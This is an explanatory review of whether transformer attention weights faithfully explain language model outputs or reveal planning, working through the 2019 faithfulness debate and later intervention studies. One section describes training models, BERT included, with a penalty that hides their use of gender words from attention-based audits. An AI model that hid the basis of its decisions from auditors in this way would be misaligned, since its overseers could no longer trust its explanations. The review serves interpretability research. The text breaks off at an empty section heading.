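# Whether attention weights explain language model behaviour and what they show about planning

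## How attention works, and what an explanation or a plan would have to be

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, carries information from one place in a text to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. As a transformer processes a text, it computes many attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each place in the text draws on each other place. The weights are easy to draw as a heatmap, which can seem to show that the model wrote one word because it drew on another. Vaswani and colleagues hoped for this kind of insight, writing that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printing examples in which the weights appeared to follow the grammar of a sentence.

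Some people also take these heatmaps as signs that a model plans, meaning that it chooses a later word and then writes towards it. Whether the heatmaps support either interpretation depends partly on how the weights are computed and partly on what "explain" and "plan" mean.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each at a numbered position. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer then adds to the vector at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

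A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which then works on each position by itself. The word at position 3 can therefore affect what happens at position 10 only through attention. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. The standard model of 2017 had eight heads per layer. Each head adds its result to the residual stream separately, so by the middle of the network the vector at a position holds much more than the token there. It may hold the subject of the sentence, or information about a word twenty positions back.

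### One row of attention, worked through

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three further vectors. The query encodes what the position looks for, the key encodes what it offers for matching, and the value is what it passes on to any position that draws on it. If one stacks the queries, keys and values of all positions into the matrices Q, K and V, the attention weights A and the result of the head are:

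A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M), result = AV

QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of positions, the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. The query and key vectors have length d, and the mask M excludes some pairs. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row, so the weights in each row of A sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes each row as a probability vector over the tokens that a position reads from, meaning the tokens it gives weight to.

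Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, long vectors would produce scores so large that the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position. The gradients, which determine how the network's parameters are adjusted, would then become extremely small, and training would stall.

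This example uses invented numbers for the text "The cat sat down" in a head with d = 4. In the row for position 3, "sat", the query is (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys at the four positions are (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1, 0). The dot products are 4, 2, 0 and 6, and dividing them by √4 = 2 gives the scores in the table.

| Position | Token | Score | Weight if position 3 may read only positions 1 to 3 | Weight if it may read every position |
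|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 2 | cat | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 3 | sat | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 4 | down | 3 | 0 | 0.64 |

In the restricted case, the powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weight on the first position is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. If the values at the first three positions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted average is (0.76, 0.33). The head multiplies this average by one more matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position 3.

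The values played no part in setting the weights. Elhage and colleagues split each head into a QK circuit, which decides where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which decides what it copies from there and how that changes the prediction. An attention map shows only the QK circuit. In one of their examples, from a one-layer model, a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The same head must then also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because what it adds to the prediction depends only on "keep". The heatmap would look alike in all four cases, with a weight on "keep", so nobody could tell from it which word the head had promoted.

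### The causal mask

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time and each prediction can depend only on the tokens before it. The mask M enforces this by adding 0 to a score when a position attends to itself or an earlier position, and minus infinity when it attends to a later one. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, the weight on every later position is exactly 0. The attention map is therefore lower triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal.

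Therefore, no attention map from an autoregressive model can show attention to unwritten text. During generation, the later words don't exist yet. If a researcher feeds in a finished text and inspects the weights, the mask still gives every later word a weight of zero, as it did for "down" in the table. These zeros come from the network's design and are present before any training.

The empty half of the attention map is not evidence against planning, though. An autoregressive model's residual stream at an existing position could represent a word that the model has not yet written, and later positions could retrieve that representation by attending to that position. The map would show this as ordinary attention to an earlier token, such as a comma or a line break, and it would look the same if that token held no such representation.

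This kind of mask is a design choice. In the 2017 translation system, only the half that produced the output had one, while the half that processed the source sentence let every position attend to every other. *LLaDA-V* (2025) compares a strict causal mask, a mask that lets each position attend to all of its own dialogue turn and to earlier turns but not to later ones, and no mask at all.

### How a diffusion language model writes

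Diffusion language models take the last option. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters, called LLaDA. Its architecture is largely that of the autoregressive model LLaMA3 with the causal mask removed. "Mask" also has a second meaning here, easily confused with M. A mask token is a placeholder at a position that has no text yet.

For each training text, the procedure draws a random rate t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask token with probability t. The model learns to predict the missing tokens from the remaining tokens on both sides. To write an answer, it starts from the prompt followed by a row of mask tokens. In each denoising step, it predicts all the masked positions at once, keeps some predictions and turns the rest back into mask tokens. A common rule is to keep the predictions the model gave the highest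 probability.

If the model fills an eight-token answer in four equal steps, it settles two tokens in each step and leaves the rest masked. The settled tokens need not be the leftmost ones, so the end of a sentence may be fixed before its middle. A user can also divide the answer into blocks, which the model fills from left to right, running the diffusion process inside each block.

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor diffusion model called iLLaDA and says that autoregressive models still dominate the field. The iLLaDA base model roughly matched the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B on average over eight benchmarks (63.9 against 63.3), but after instruction training it trailed by ten points (67.1 against 77.1). iLLaDA has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each denoising step produces 1,024 attention maps. A single heatmap therefore shows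 either one map selected from many or an average over them.

The last column of the table shows how removing the causal mask changes a row. Position 3 now gives 0.64 of its attention to position 4. In a diffusion model, position 4 might hold the word "down", already settled in an earlier step, or only a mask token. If it held a mask token with the same key as "down", the map would show a large weight on a position to the right that has no text in it, which is impossible in an autoregressive model but ordinary in a diffusion model.

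In the first layer, a masked position later in the text contains only the mask token's vector and information about its location. In later layers, it also contains whatever earlier heads and feed-forward networks have added, which could include a guess at the missing word, a summary of the prompt, or information that serves no purpose. The attention weight on that position doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it can't show on its own that the model is attending to a future word.

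### Three claims that a heatmap may be used to support

People who present an attention map as evidence may have any of three claims in mind.

The reading claim is that a given head, at a given position, drew on another position in a certain proportion. The attention map establishes this because the weight is the coefficient in the weighted average. The claim is about positions rather than the words at those positions. A weight of 0.67 on the position of "The" means that the value vector there was weighted by 0.67 in the average, and after a few layers that vector may have little to do with "The".

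The influence claim is that this position changed the output. The value vector, the matrix that follows it, the other heads, the feed-forward networks and every later layer all come between an attention weight and the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that one head may give a token little weight because another head already attends to it and does the same job, so a low weight in one map is poor evidence that the token does not matter.

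To say that a model planned is to say that it represented something that would come later in the text, and that this representation affected what it wrote before that point. An attention weight gives no direct information about whether either happened.

Observing what a model attends to does not establish what influences its output, which requires intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this distinction using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether A goes together with B. The next covers the effects of changing A. The top rung covers whether B would have differed for a particular input had A been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one.

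The running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) can predict refusal from some layer, refusal is decodable there. That doesn't establish that the layer produces the refusal, since an earlier layer could cause both the refusal and the signal the probe detects. If overwriting the vectors at that layer changes the refusal rate, that is evidence that the layer influences refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that refusal happens only there, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

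Attention weights fit this ladder a little awkwardly. Unlike a probe, they are part of the mechanism, as defenders of attention as explanation rightly point out. But that does not show how much difference they make. Measuring that requires an intervention, such as deleting a word from the input, setting an attention weight to zero, blanking out a whole head (ablation), or replacing an internal vector with the corresponding one from another run (activation patching). Each intervention measures a slightly different effect. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are after before they measure anything, and much of the confusion over attention maps comes from skipping this step.

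### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the prediction, which may be worse than having no account.

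An explanation can also be useful without showing how a system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, since sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached any answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility as a third quality alongside the other two, and lists attention weights among the methods for scoring the importance of input tokens.

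Attention maps are especially prone to this problem because they so often look plausible. For example, a map in which "it" attends to "the animal" looks right to anyone who knows English. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such reactions should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. A heatmap can instead be tested as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. If the claim is correct, erasing the tokens with high scores should change the output, and erasing those with low scores should leave it much the same.

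This check has its own weakness because it assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, which is often false. In fact-checking, a name in the claim may matter only because the same name occurs in the evidence, and Sun notes that scores for single tokens cannot express such a link. A full attention map pairs positions, but averaging its rows into one score per word removes the pairing.

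The standard should also not be impossibly high. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always go wrong on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep proving by counterexample that methods are unfaithful. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. That seems the right question to ask about attention weights, even though the best-known dispute about them, in 2019, began over whether attention is explanation.

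### What counts as planning

Planning also needs a definition. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two stages, both directed at a goal, which is one or more tokens at a later position. In forward planning, the model creates a representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of the goal. In backward planning, it uses that representation to generate the tokens in between. The planning is successful if the representation helps to cause the goal tokens and the tokens in between make the goal more likely. It is implicit if the representation exists only in the model's internal vectors, and explicit if the model writes it out, as in an outline.

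If the answer to a question is "an elephant", forward planning would mean that the model already represents "elephant" by the time it reaches the question mark, in a way that later leads it to write the word. Backward planning would mean that this representation makes it write "an" rather than "a". In a rhyming couplet, the goal is the last word of the second line, and backward planning would mean using that goal to choose the words that lead up to it.

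Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use nearly the same pair of conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They explain why being able to decode a future token does not amount to planning, and why the forward condition is not enough without the backward one. When a model writes the series 0, 2, 4, 6, the next tokens are so predictable that a probe could probably read several of them from its internal vectors, but writing the series takes no planning. Similarly, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the forward condition. It does not meet the backward one, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation did not affect the wording that led to "Austin".

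Maar and colleagues require causal evidence for planning to count as successful, while Hanna and Ameisen require it for a representation to count as planning at all. Both look for this evidence by intervening on the model. The backward condition is the more distinctive of the two conditions, and the one other authors most often leave out.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish between a "planning-compatible" representation, from which a probe can decode the coming rhyme, and a "causally active planning site", where replacing the internal vector makes the model output another rhyme. The second, stricter notion amounts to forward planning with causal evidence, but it does not require the words before the rhyme to change too. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires an internal feature that points to a future token and affects that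 token when suppressed at an earlier position.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the term even more loosely, counting as planning any organisation of intermediate computations that supports coherent text over a long range. That could describe most of what a competent model does. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, ask the narrower question of whether a model computes things at one position only because later positions will need them, which they call pre-caching. The alternative, breadcrumbs, is that the features most useful for the next token also happen to be useful later. To test this, they blocked the training signal from later positions to earlier ones, so that pre-caching could not develop. Small models the size of GPT-2 performed almost as well with this training, which favours breadcrumbs, but pre-caching became more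 important with scale. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds another reason a model may compute features with no immediate use. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position will also appear at others where it has no immediate use.

Pre-caching in this sense is preparation, but it doesn't have to involve a particular later word. An attention map can't distinguish it from breadcrumbs, because in both cases a later position attends to an earlier one and retrieves useful information. The two differ in why the model learned to store that information at the earlier position.

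## Whether changing attention weights changes the output

If an attention weight influences an output, changing the weight should change the output. Researchers began testing this in 2019. Most of the results concern text classifiers with a recurrent network and one attention layer, which are far smaller than large language models. A typical one labels film reviews positive or negative. People now often cite these results as though they were about large language models.

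A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The most common kind in these experiments, the BiLSTM, reads the text once in each direction and joins the two summaries at each word into a vector called the hidden state. In a review, the hidden state for "film" can therefore hold information about any other word. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and takes the weighted average, which a small final layer turns into a decision. Such a model has one attention map with a single row, which is easy to read as a list of the words that determined the decision.

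### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both conditions on seven two-way classification tasks, with texts ranging from tweets to hospital discharge summaries, and on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

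The study checked whether attention weights agreed with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's input, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures how much the prediction changes. Each measure ranks the words, and Kendall's τ compares that ranking with the ranking by attention weight. It is 1 if the two rankings order every pair of words the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one reverses the other.

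On IMDB film reviews, τ between the attention and gradient rankings averaged 0.37, meaning that they agreed on roughly seven pairs in ten. Between attention and leave-one-out, it averaged about 0.30. When the task was telling hockey posts from baseball posts, τ between attention and gradients was only about 0.1. In most cases, gradients and leave-one-out agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention.

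Low agreement does not show which measure is wrong, and Jain and Wallace say that neither alternative is ground truth. They also concede that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower τ, since each method ranks such words more or less at random. But that noise should lower τ for any encoder, and when they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ with gradients rose to about 0.65 on IMDB and 0.81 on a task about types of anaemia. The low agreement therefore probably arises because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words, which means that a weight on a position is not simply a weight on the word there.

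They then changed the weights and left the hidden states alone. Shuffling the weights at random, 100 times per text, often made little difference to the output, even where one word had held a large share of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" in "what a waste of time" and the substitute weights on "was", but the output was 0.01 both times.

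The diabetes task was an exception. When a discharge summary showed that the patient had diabetes, moving attention to other words changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that this is because a few words in those summaries provide nearly all the evidence for the diagnosis.

An example with two positions shows how such a swap can leave a prediction almost unchanged. Suppose the hidden state at the first position would give a score of 2.0 if it received all the weight, and the one at the second would give 2.1. Under weights of (0.9, 0.1), the score is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 2.01. Under (0.1, 0.9), it is 2.09. The logistic function converts these scores to probabilities of 0.882 and 0.890. The swap reverses the heatmap, with a divergence of 0.37, but changes the probability by only 0.008, which is within Jain and Wallace's limit. If the two scores were 2.0 and −2.0 instead,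 the same swap would change the probability from 0.83 to 0.17.

The swap therefore tests the hidden states as much as the weights. If the hidden states all point the same way, reweighting them can't change the output much, and recurrent networks tend to produce hidden states that resemble one another. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites work by Mohankumar and colleagues that found this resemblance. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained a model to keep its hidden states more distinct, erasing attention weights changed its decisions more easily. In the two-position example, neither heatmap explains the decision well, because neither shows that both positions favoured the same answer and that either would have been enough.

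### Erasing the positions with the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim: that attention weights correctly rank hidden states by importance, regardless of which words those states represent. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of reviews. The main model attended to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and Serrano and Smith erased whole sentences. The table gives the share of test documents on which the decision changed.

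| Dataset | After erasing the sentence with the largest weight | After erasing another sentence at random |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision two to five times as often as erasing another sentence, so the largest weight is somewhat informative. But at least 85% of decisions stayed the same when it was erased, even though documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. Redundancy probably explains much of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough for the decision. The two-position example is redundant in the same way, since erasing either position still leaves a score of 2.0 or 2.1.

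To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith erased positions in ranked order until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention weight usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often did better. In every model with an encoder, the documents on which the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models that attended directly to hundreds of words, changing a decision often required erasing a very large share of the words under any ranking, too many for anyone to take in as an explanation.

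The encoder also made a large difference here. In models with no encoder, where each position holds only its own word, far fewer erasures changed the decision, and attention weights did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith examined only the last attention layer of classifiers. They warn that a change of decision is too crude a measure for a language model, because almost any edit might change the next word.

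### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

The best-known reply is Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be unique. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same output.

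They proposed four tests and ran them on the two-way classification tasks. The table gives F1 scores for four tasks. These scores combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1. SST is a set of single sentences from film reviews. The "word-by-word model" is a small network that processes each word without using its neighbours.

| Model and source of its attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
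|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

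If a model does as well when every position gets the same weight, it hardly needs attention, and swapping the weights proves little. On the two news tasks, equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later tests. F1 fell substantially on the diabetes task, which fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention mattered there.

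**Random seeds.** Two training runs that start from different random parameters can end with different attention weights, so some divergence is normal. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this divergence by training eight models. The attention weights were similar across models on the SST dataset but varied widely on the diabetes dataset for patients without the disease. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are therefore less surprising. This weakens the case against attention, but it is also a problem for interpreting attention heatmaps, because they change with the random seed.

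**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** The word-by word model used fixed attention weights taken from the trained BiLSTM. It did better with them than with equal weights or weights it learned for itself. The BiLSTM's weights therefore mark words that are informative about the task, but this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. A human reader's highlights might help the simpler model just as much, and they would reveal nothing about the BiLSTM.

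Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the original's predictions while producing different attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text. On IMDB, one such model reached an average divergence of 0.62 from the original weights and still had an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes, a similar divergence (0.65) came with a larger drop in F1, to 0.690. Models with misleading weights can therefore exist, but how easy they are to produce depends on the task, and Jain and Wallace's search made it look easier than it is.

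When the word-by-word model had to use the adversary's weights (last row of the table), it did much worse than with the original weights on every dataset except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversary's weights are not as good an explanation as the original ones. But the IMDB adversary classified reviews as well as the original model did, even though its weights were a worse guide to the informative words than equal weights (0.700 against 0.863). A user could not tell from its accuracy that its heatmap was misleading.

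The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative weights should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction. They argue that attention can still provide a plausible explanation, and that researchers should test it for each model and dataset.

### Models trained to hide what they use

An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender might check how much attention it gives to words such as "she" and "Mr". Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a developer could defeat that check. They added a penalty to the training objective:

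penalty = −λ log(1 − s)

Here s is the total attention on a list of forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 4.6λ when s is 0.99, 0.69λ when s is 0.5, and almost nothing when s is close to 0. Training therefore pushes attention off the forbidden words, but does nothing to stop the model from using them.

To make sure the models still used these words, Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks that are harder without them. In one, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a useful clue. A BiLSTM scored 96.4% with the gender words and 93.3% without them. After training with the penalty, it still scored 96.4%, but the share of attention on gender words had dropped from 50.3% to 0.08%.

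The same was true of BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. In a task where pronouns alone determined the right answer, BERT's accuracy was only 72.8% when the pronouns were removed. When they were left in and training penalized whichever head attended to them most, BERT scored 99.9% with less than 0.001% of the attention on them. The method failed for smaller models on one sentiment task, where a BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. BERT lost almost no accuracy on that task, which suggests that larger models have more ways to use words without their attention weights showing it.

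A BiLSTM can work around low attention weights by copying the information into the hidden states of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on pronouns to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still got over 99% of the pronoun task right. A model without an encoder cannot copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Before the weights were set to zero, this model had made up for tiny weights with longer vectors. A vector 100 times the usual length adds as much at a weight of 0.01 as an ordinary vector does at a weight of 1.

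Pruthi and colleagues also showed the heatmaps to three graduate students, along with predictions from three models that were all about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention weights, and 0% when they saw either kind of manipulated weights. They rated how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions at 3.00 out of 4 for the ordinary weights, 2.67 for those trained with the penalty, and 1.00 for Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights. The adversarial weights rated poorly because they often put all the attention on one uninformative word. The sample was tiny, though the students' answers agreed almost perfectly.

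These experiments show that a low attention weight on a word does not prove that the model ignored it, especially when the developer has a reason to hide the word's use. Ordinary training does not include the penalty used in these experiments, so they do not show that ordinary attention maps mislead in this way.

### Attribution methods and human users

Bastings and Filippova thought that researchers should focus on input attribution methods, also called saliency methods, instead of attention. They observed that in most papers on attention as explanation, the goal is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied reader is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input attribution methods had already been designed for that purpose. They trace the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step along the way. Critics of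 attention even used gradients to judge it, which raises the question of why they would not use gradients in the first place.

A simple method of this kind multiplies the gradient for each word by the word's input vector. Suppose a model's score is 3a + b, with a = 0 and b = 2. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the score is more sensitive to a, but the products are 0 and 2, which correctly assign the whole score to b. Other methods average gradients over a series of inputs, pass relevance backwards layer by layer, or delete words and measure the effect. Gradient methods need only a backward pass beyond the usual forward pass, so convenience is a weak argument for using attention.

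Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that attribution methods have limits too. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Some attribution methods give unreliable results, and scores for single words miss the links between words, as Sun also notes. Bastings and Filippova also accepted that attention might suit other users and goals. For instance, Strout and colleagues found that people completed a task faster with highlights from a model whose attention had been trained on examples of good highlights.

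Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heatmaps of other kinds help lay users predict when a network will be right. They randomly assigned 180 people to nine groups, all of which saw images with the predictions of a network that identifies birds. Five groups also saw heatmaps, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation. The participants then judged which images the network would get right. Those who had seen heatmaps did no better than those who had seen no explanation. People did significantly better with explanations based on concepts such as stripes, or with ones that showed what change to the image would alter the network's answer.

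The title is misleading because none of the heatmaps showed attention weights. They came from methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the alternatives that Bastings and Filippova discuss. If anything, the study shows that switching from attention to attribution would not by itself help lay people predict a model's mistakes. Akula and Zhu chose image classification because they considered heatmaps faithful there, so if they were right, even a faithful heatmap may be of little use to lay people.

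### Evidence from language models

Results from small classifiers may not carry over to models that generate text. Classifiers often rely little on attention, but translation models rely on it heavily. In Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent translation model, replacing the learned weights with equal ones cut the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 24.4 to 18.5. Language models rely on attention even more because they have no other way to move information between positions, but they also have far more heads and layers than the small classifiers.

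Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their experiment leaves the weights as they are and edits the text, to see whether the tokens with the most attention are enough to sustain a prediction. They average the attention weights over all layers and heads to get one score per token, keep the top 20% of tokens, and remove the rest. They then measure how much of the prediction survives:

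retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, which is 0.28 above the 0.50 it gives an empty text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, or 0.22 above the empty text, so the retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79.

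That figure means little alone, because other tokens might have done just as well. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeat the procedure with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attention-based choice beats, so beating 46 of the 50 gives a win rate of 92%. Chance would give a rate of 50%, and a lower rate means that the tokens with the most attention did worse than a random pick.

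Deleting the unselected tokens leaves an unnatural fragment of text, so the test was also run with those tokens replaced by tokens from other examples. Replacement preserves the length of the text but may introduce misleading words. In the film example, it lowers the retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. The table gives some of the results for attention across the models and datasets.

| Model | Task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
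|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | IMDB reviews | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IMDB reviews | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IMDB reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Under deletion, win rates ranged from 44.0% to 94.9% across all models and datasets. Both extremes come from the same film reviews, so the difference lies in the model. The choice of test also matters. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention looks like an excellent guide under deletion but worse than chance under replacement. Changing the wording of the prompt moved GPT-2's win rate on short film reviews from 72.7% to 43.4%. These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and they suggest that the test should be specified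 too.

Gradients did worse than attention under deletion, with win rates below 50% for 14 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 4 for attention. In several examples, gradients highlighted "a" but not the adjectives. This counts against simple gradients as a replacement for attention in language models, though not against every attribution method. Basu and Chakraborty did not test integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, on the larger models because it needed too much memory.

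They also checked whether explanations that match human judgement are more faithful. For three of the models, they compared the selected tokens with the words people had marked as the reasons for an answer. The overlap had practically no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value), so a heatmap that highlights the words a person would choose is no more likely to pass the test.

### Shifting attention inside a language model

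Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention weights directly. They had measured how average attention declines with distance, and found that in GPT-2 a token 80 positions back receives about 92% less weight than one 5 positions back. They wanted to know whether this decline limits the use of earlier text, and whether function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help relay information over long distances.

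The intervention adds a constant to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all layers and heads. In the earlier example of "The cat sat down", adding 2 to the score of "The" would raise its weight in the row for "sat" from 0.67 to 0.94. The effect in real models was much smaller, partly because all the function tokens in a text get the same increase and compete with one another. The mean weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, so the share of all attention that moved was much smaller.

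Increasing attention to function tokens did not change behaviour as the relay idea predicts. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no significant improvement. The 3-billion-parameter Llama got worse, by up to 5 percentage points on the paper's measure of degradation, but this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by 2.8 points at a distance of 15 tokens and worsened by 1.5 points at 40, and the changes roughly cancelled out over all distances.

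Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing without controlling it. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tests only whether a general increase in attention to function tokens helps. They gave every head the same bonus, which could help in some heads and do harm in others, so a particular head's weights could still matter a great deal. They also confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so it may have been weaker at the long distances where they report no benefit.

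Their second argument comes from a retrieval task, in which a model had to recall a name from among several similar facts. They say the results contradict what the decline in attention would predict, but the comparison they stress fits that prediction. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B, whose attention had declined less, ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the smaller Llama. Better evidence for their claim is that both models did better as the distance grew, while attention fell. This is still uncertain, because increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

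Dangal and Shakya also tried inserting commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, this lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens later by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words at random places. They infer that function tokens matter through the information the model gathers at their positions rather than the amount of attention they receive. This is plausible, but the two interventions do not cleanly separate the explanations. A bonus that applies in every layer also changes the information available to later layers at those positions, and the commas and random words were inserted at different places in the text.

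## Why a large weight can carry little information

A position can receive most of a head's attention and still add almost nothing to the output. The head multiplies each weight by a vector, so a large weight on a short vector may contribute little. The contribution also depends on other heads and layers, which determine what the vector contains and what happens to it afterwards.

### The length of the value vector

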